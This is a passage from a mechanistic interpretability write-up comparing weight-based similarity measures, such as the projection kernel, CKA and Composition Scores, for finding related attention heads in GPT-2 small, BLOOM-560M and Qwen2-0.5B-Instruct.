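Once the output matrix W_O is transposed, each of a head's four weight matrices has 768 rows, one for each coordinate of the residual stream, and 64 columns. These columns span a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, which contains every direction the head can read from (for queries, keys and values) or write to (for outputs).

The projection kernel measures how much two of these subspaces overlap. Let U and U′ be matrices whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the two subspaces. The projection kernel is then

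PK = ‖UᵀU′‖²_F = Σ cos²θᵢ,

where the θᵢ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If one head reads coordinates 1 and 2 and another reads coordinates 2 and 3, the angles are 0° and 90° and the projection kernel is 1, the number of dimensions they share. For heads in GPT-2 small it can range from 0 to 64. Random subspaces of this size share the equivalent of 64² / 768 = 5.3 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the trained model, two matrices of the same type share 7.7 on average.

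The Composition Score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, measures how strongly a later head responds to what an earlier head writes. Marking the later head's matrices with a prime, the score from outputs to queries is

‖W_V W_O W_Q′ W_K′ᵀ‖_F / (‖W_V W_O‖_F · ‖W_Q′ W_K′ᵀ‖_F).

The product in the numerator represents a path through both heads. The earlier head reads the stream through W_V and writes to it through W_O. The later head then turns the result into a query and matches it against keys. For the other two routes, W_K′W_Q′ᵀ or W_V′W_O′ replaces W_Q′W_K′ᵀ.

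Yamagiwa and colleagues also tried a simpler version with just the two matrices that meet in the stream. For matrices A and B with 768 rows each, it is ‖AᵀB‖_F / (‖A‖_F ‖B‖_F). This has the same numerator as the weight CKA formula of Chen and colleagues, before squaring, and the two scores are closely related:

CKA = (simple score)² · √(γ_A γ_B),

where γ is the participation ratio of a head's weights. If every head had the same γ, both scores would rank all pairs of heads identically. The simple score is therefore the best available guide to how CKA would have performed with the coordinates as rows.

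Procrustes similarity, the last of the five, is based on the mismatch that remains after the best rotation. The rotation acts on the 768 coordinates of the stream, so it can rotate any head's subspace onto any other head's. Like transposed CKA, Procrustes similarity therefore can't show whether two heads read the same part of the stream.

### Finding the labeled heads

The first test used the 9,504 pairs of a head in an earlier layer and a head in a later one. Yamagiwa and colleagues scored how well the earlier head's output weights matched the later head's query, key or value weights, and ranked the pairs by score. Going down each ranking, they measured what share of the heads seen so far were labeled (precision) and what share of all labeled heads they had found (recall). The area under the curve of precision against recall, or PR-AUC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.25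 for a random one, because a quarter of the heads have labels.

| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Linear CKA (transposed) | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |
| Simple Composition Score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Composition Score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

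CKA's second place is surprising because the score ignores which part of the stream the heads use. It probably ranked high because most of its highest-scoring pairs were in late layers, and 10 of the 24 heads (42%) in the last two layers have labels. Ranking pairs by depth alone, from the last layers to the first, would give a PR-AUC of about 0.34, nearly as good as CKA's 0.356.

The 60 highest-scoring pairs under each measure, 20 for each route, fit this explanation. CKA's pairs involved only 24 different heads, which were densely connected to one another and showed no relationships with heads in early layers, while the projection kernel's pairs involved 52. CKA still looked better by a simple count, since 51 of its 60 pairs included a labeled head, compared with 42 for the projection kernel.

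The test also counts a high score between two labeled heads, such as a duplicate token head and a backup name mover, as a success even if neither affects the other. The individual pairs are more informative. The projection kernel gave high output-to-query scores to the pairs linking head 10 of layer 8, an S-inhibition head, to one name mover and two backup name movers. This agrees with *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which traced the model's computation on 100 prompts and found that S-inhibition heads were the strongest influence on the name movers' queries but only the tenth strongest on their keys. The Composition Score did not rank these three pairs among its top 30.

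The projection kernel linked the outputs of previous token heads to the keys of induction heads. This fits how induction is thought to work, where a previous token head marks each token with the one before it and an induction head detects that mark. But the projection kernel missed some known links, such as those from duplicate token heads to S-inhibition heads.

CKA's lead on output-to-value pairs, 0.409 against 0.289, depends partly on which heads have labels. Many of the projection kernel's highest scores there were for pairs ending at head 7 of layer 4, which has no label from the task. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this head gives the current token 36% of its attention on average. Its values overlap with what many earlier heads write, and its outputs overlap with what many later heads read. The head may be a relay, although the residual stream already carries information forward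 without it. If it is a relay, those high scores reflect real connections between heads, and the test wrongly counted them against the projection kernel.

### Heads with the same function

The second test, which is closer to the usual purpose of CKA, is whether heads that do the same job have more similar weights than other heads. For each class and each type of weight, Yamagiwa and colleagues checked whether pairs within the class ranked above the rest of the 10,296 pairs of heads. They reported PR-AUC and ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random pair from the class scores higher than a random pair from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

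| Measure | Mean ROC-AUC | Mean PR-AUC | PR-AUC for the keys of induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.809 | 0.047 | 0.685 |
| Simple Composition Score | 0.792 | 0.016 | 0.137 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.787 | 0.038 | 0.003 |
| Composition Score | 0.785 | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| Linear CKA (transposed) | 0.715 | 0.021 | 0.002 |

CKA had the lowest ROC-AUC. It had a higher mean PR-AUC than both Composition Scores, but almost four-fifths of that mean came from the name movers, a class with only three pairs. Classes this small make the averages unreliable. The negative name movers form a single pair, so their result depends only on where that pair ranks.

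The six induction heads give a clearer comparison because they form 15 pairs. The projection kernel ranked most of these pairs near the top when it compared keys. Transposed CKA had a PR-AUC of 0.002, which is practically chance, since guessing would give about 0.0015. The six heads read similar parts of the residual stream for their keys, as one would expect if they all use the information that previous token heads write there, but transposed CKA can't detect this.

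For previous token heads, CKA did worse than guessing, with a ROC-AUC of 0.27 for queries and 0.25 for keys. These heads are in layers 2 to 6, and transposed CKA tends to give early heads low scores, probably because their weights are concentrated in a few dimensions. On the same pairs, the Composition Score reached 0.90 and 0.93, compared with 0.75 and 0.73 for the projection kernel.

The labels also make the test stricter than necessary. Each head has only one label, although some heads have several functions. A name mover and a backup name mover count as a mismatch, so a measure that correctly rates them as similar gets a lower score.

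### Stretching a head without changing it

Whichever way round CKA treats the matrices, it can change when M and M⁻ᵀ rescale a head's keys and queries, although the head's attention stays the same. The projection kernel doesn't change. Suppose a head has two dimensions and its key matrix W has two perpendicular columns of length 1. Let M be diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first column by ten and leaves the second alone. Since WᵀW is the identity matrix, the uncentered CKA between the old and new keys is

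‖WᵀWM‖²_F / (‖WᵀW‖_F · ‖MWᵀWM‖_F) = (100 + 1) / (√2 · √10,001) = 0.71.

The old and new columns span the same plane, so the projection kernel is 2, the maximum for a head of this size. With 64 columns instead of two, stretching one column tenfold lowers CKA to 0.20, again without changing what the head does.

Trained heads may not differ this much through stretching alone. Among pairs of query and key matrices that give the same attention, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when W_QᵀW_Q equals W_KᵀW_K. Weight decay penalizes that sum, so it pushes training towards this balance. Once the matrices are balanced, only rotations remain free, and CKA with the coordinates as rows already ignores those.

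The test results also suggest that invariance to M isn't the main reason for the projection kernel's lead. The Composition Score has the same invariance, because M cancels in the products it uses, but its mean PR-AUC in the first test was only 0.265. The simple version lacks the invariance and still did slightly better, at 0.303. Unlike both, the projection kernel gives every direction equal weight. For the pairs with the highest Composition Scores, a few dozen of the 4,096 combinations of directions usually supplied most of the score, while the projection kernel spread its total much more evenly.

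### The projection kernel as a form of CKA

The projection kernel is closely related to the weight CKA of Chen and colleagues. Suppose we first orthonormalize both heads' weights, replacing each matrix with U or U′ from the definition above. Because UᵀU is the 64-by-64 identity matrix, its Frobenius norm is √64 = 8, and the same holds for U′. With the coordinates as rows, uncentered CKA becomes

‖UᵀU′‖²_F / (8 · 8) = PK / 64.

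So the projection kernel divided by the head dimension is CKA on weights rescaled so that all their directions have the same size. After this rescaling, the transposed version would give 1 for every pair of heads, because it compares UᵀU with U′ᵀU′ and both are the identity matrix.

The two measures in the GPT-2 small test use different information about a head. Each weight matrix can be written as W = US, where U gives the subspace the head uses and S = (WᵀW)^½ gives how large the weights are along each direction and how the head's dimensions relate. The projection kernel depends only on U, and transposed CKA depends only on S. The test therefore provides little evidence about the version of CKA with the coordinates as rows, which depends on both U and S.

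PK / 64 is also the mean squared canonical correlation between the two weight matrices, apart from the centering. Kornblith and colleagues rejected CCA for activations, partly because a score with this invariance can't be used to distinguish layers when there are at least as many neurons as examples. That objection doesn't apply here, because the examples are the 768 coordinates and the neurons are the 64 head dimensions, so there are 12 times as many examples as neurons. A 64-dimensional subspace leaves out most of the stream, so two heads can easily use different subspaces. If each head had 768 dimensions, every subspace would be the entire stream and the projection kernel would be 768 for every pair.

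Their other objection, that the size of each direction is informative, still has some merit. A head may have large weights in ten directions and tiny ones in the other 54, but the projection kernel counts all 64 equally. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked that the matrices have close to full rank, but a direction can count towards the rank even if its weights are tiny. They also note that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found high Composition Scores between S-inhibition heads and name movers using only a few directions. If heads communicate through only a few directions, averaging over all 64 weakens the signal.

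However, equal weighting made the results more stable. Researchers often simplify GPT-2's weights before analyzing them, without changing the model's output. They fold the learned factors of each normalization step into the matrices that follow and remove a component that normalization would delete anyway. After this simplification, 57 of the 60 highest-scoring pairs stayed in the list with the projection kernel, but only 16 did with the Composition Score. This stability isn't guaranteed, because folding in the factors rescales the coordinates of the residual stream and can change a head's subspace, but in GPT-2 small the subspaces evidently changed very little.

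### Two other models

Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the tests on BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a more recent design with rotary position encoding. The labels again combined heads from earlier work on the same task with heads chosen by their attention patterns. For the first test, the mean PR-AUC was:

| Model | Share of heads with labels | Projection kernel | Simple Composition Score | Composition Score | Linear CKA (transposed) |
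|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.303 | 0.265 | 0.356 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.11 | 0.268 | 0.224 | 0.141 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.251 | 0.222 | 0.190 | 0.092 |

The projection kernel scored at least twice the share of labeled heads in both new models. CKA scored slightly above that share in BLOOM and below it in Qwen, which supports the view that it came second in GPT-2 small more because of where the labeled heads were than because of their weights. The simple Composition Score came second in both new models. If CKA with the coordinates as rows behaves like the Composition Score, it should do better than the transposed version tested here, though probably not as well as the projection kernel.

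On pairs with the same function, CKA's mean ROC-AUC was 0.53 in BLOOM and 0.51 in Qwen, barely above guessing. Grouped-query attention inflates its mean PR-AUC in Qwen, which was 0.024 compared with 0.032 for the projection kernel. Each layer of Qwen has 14 query heads but two key-value heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the shared matrices to get one per query head, so many pairs had identical key and value matrices, and any reasonable measure gives identical matrices its top score.

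With rotary encoding, M can no longer stretch one key dimension on its own, but it can still stretch both dimensions of a rotating pair by the same factor. CKA on keys is therefore still sensitive to changes that have no effect.

All three models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the task-based labels come from a single task. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison on other tasks for which researchers have identified the relevant heads, such as predicting an end year later than a given start year or completing a Python function's documentation.
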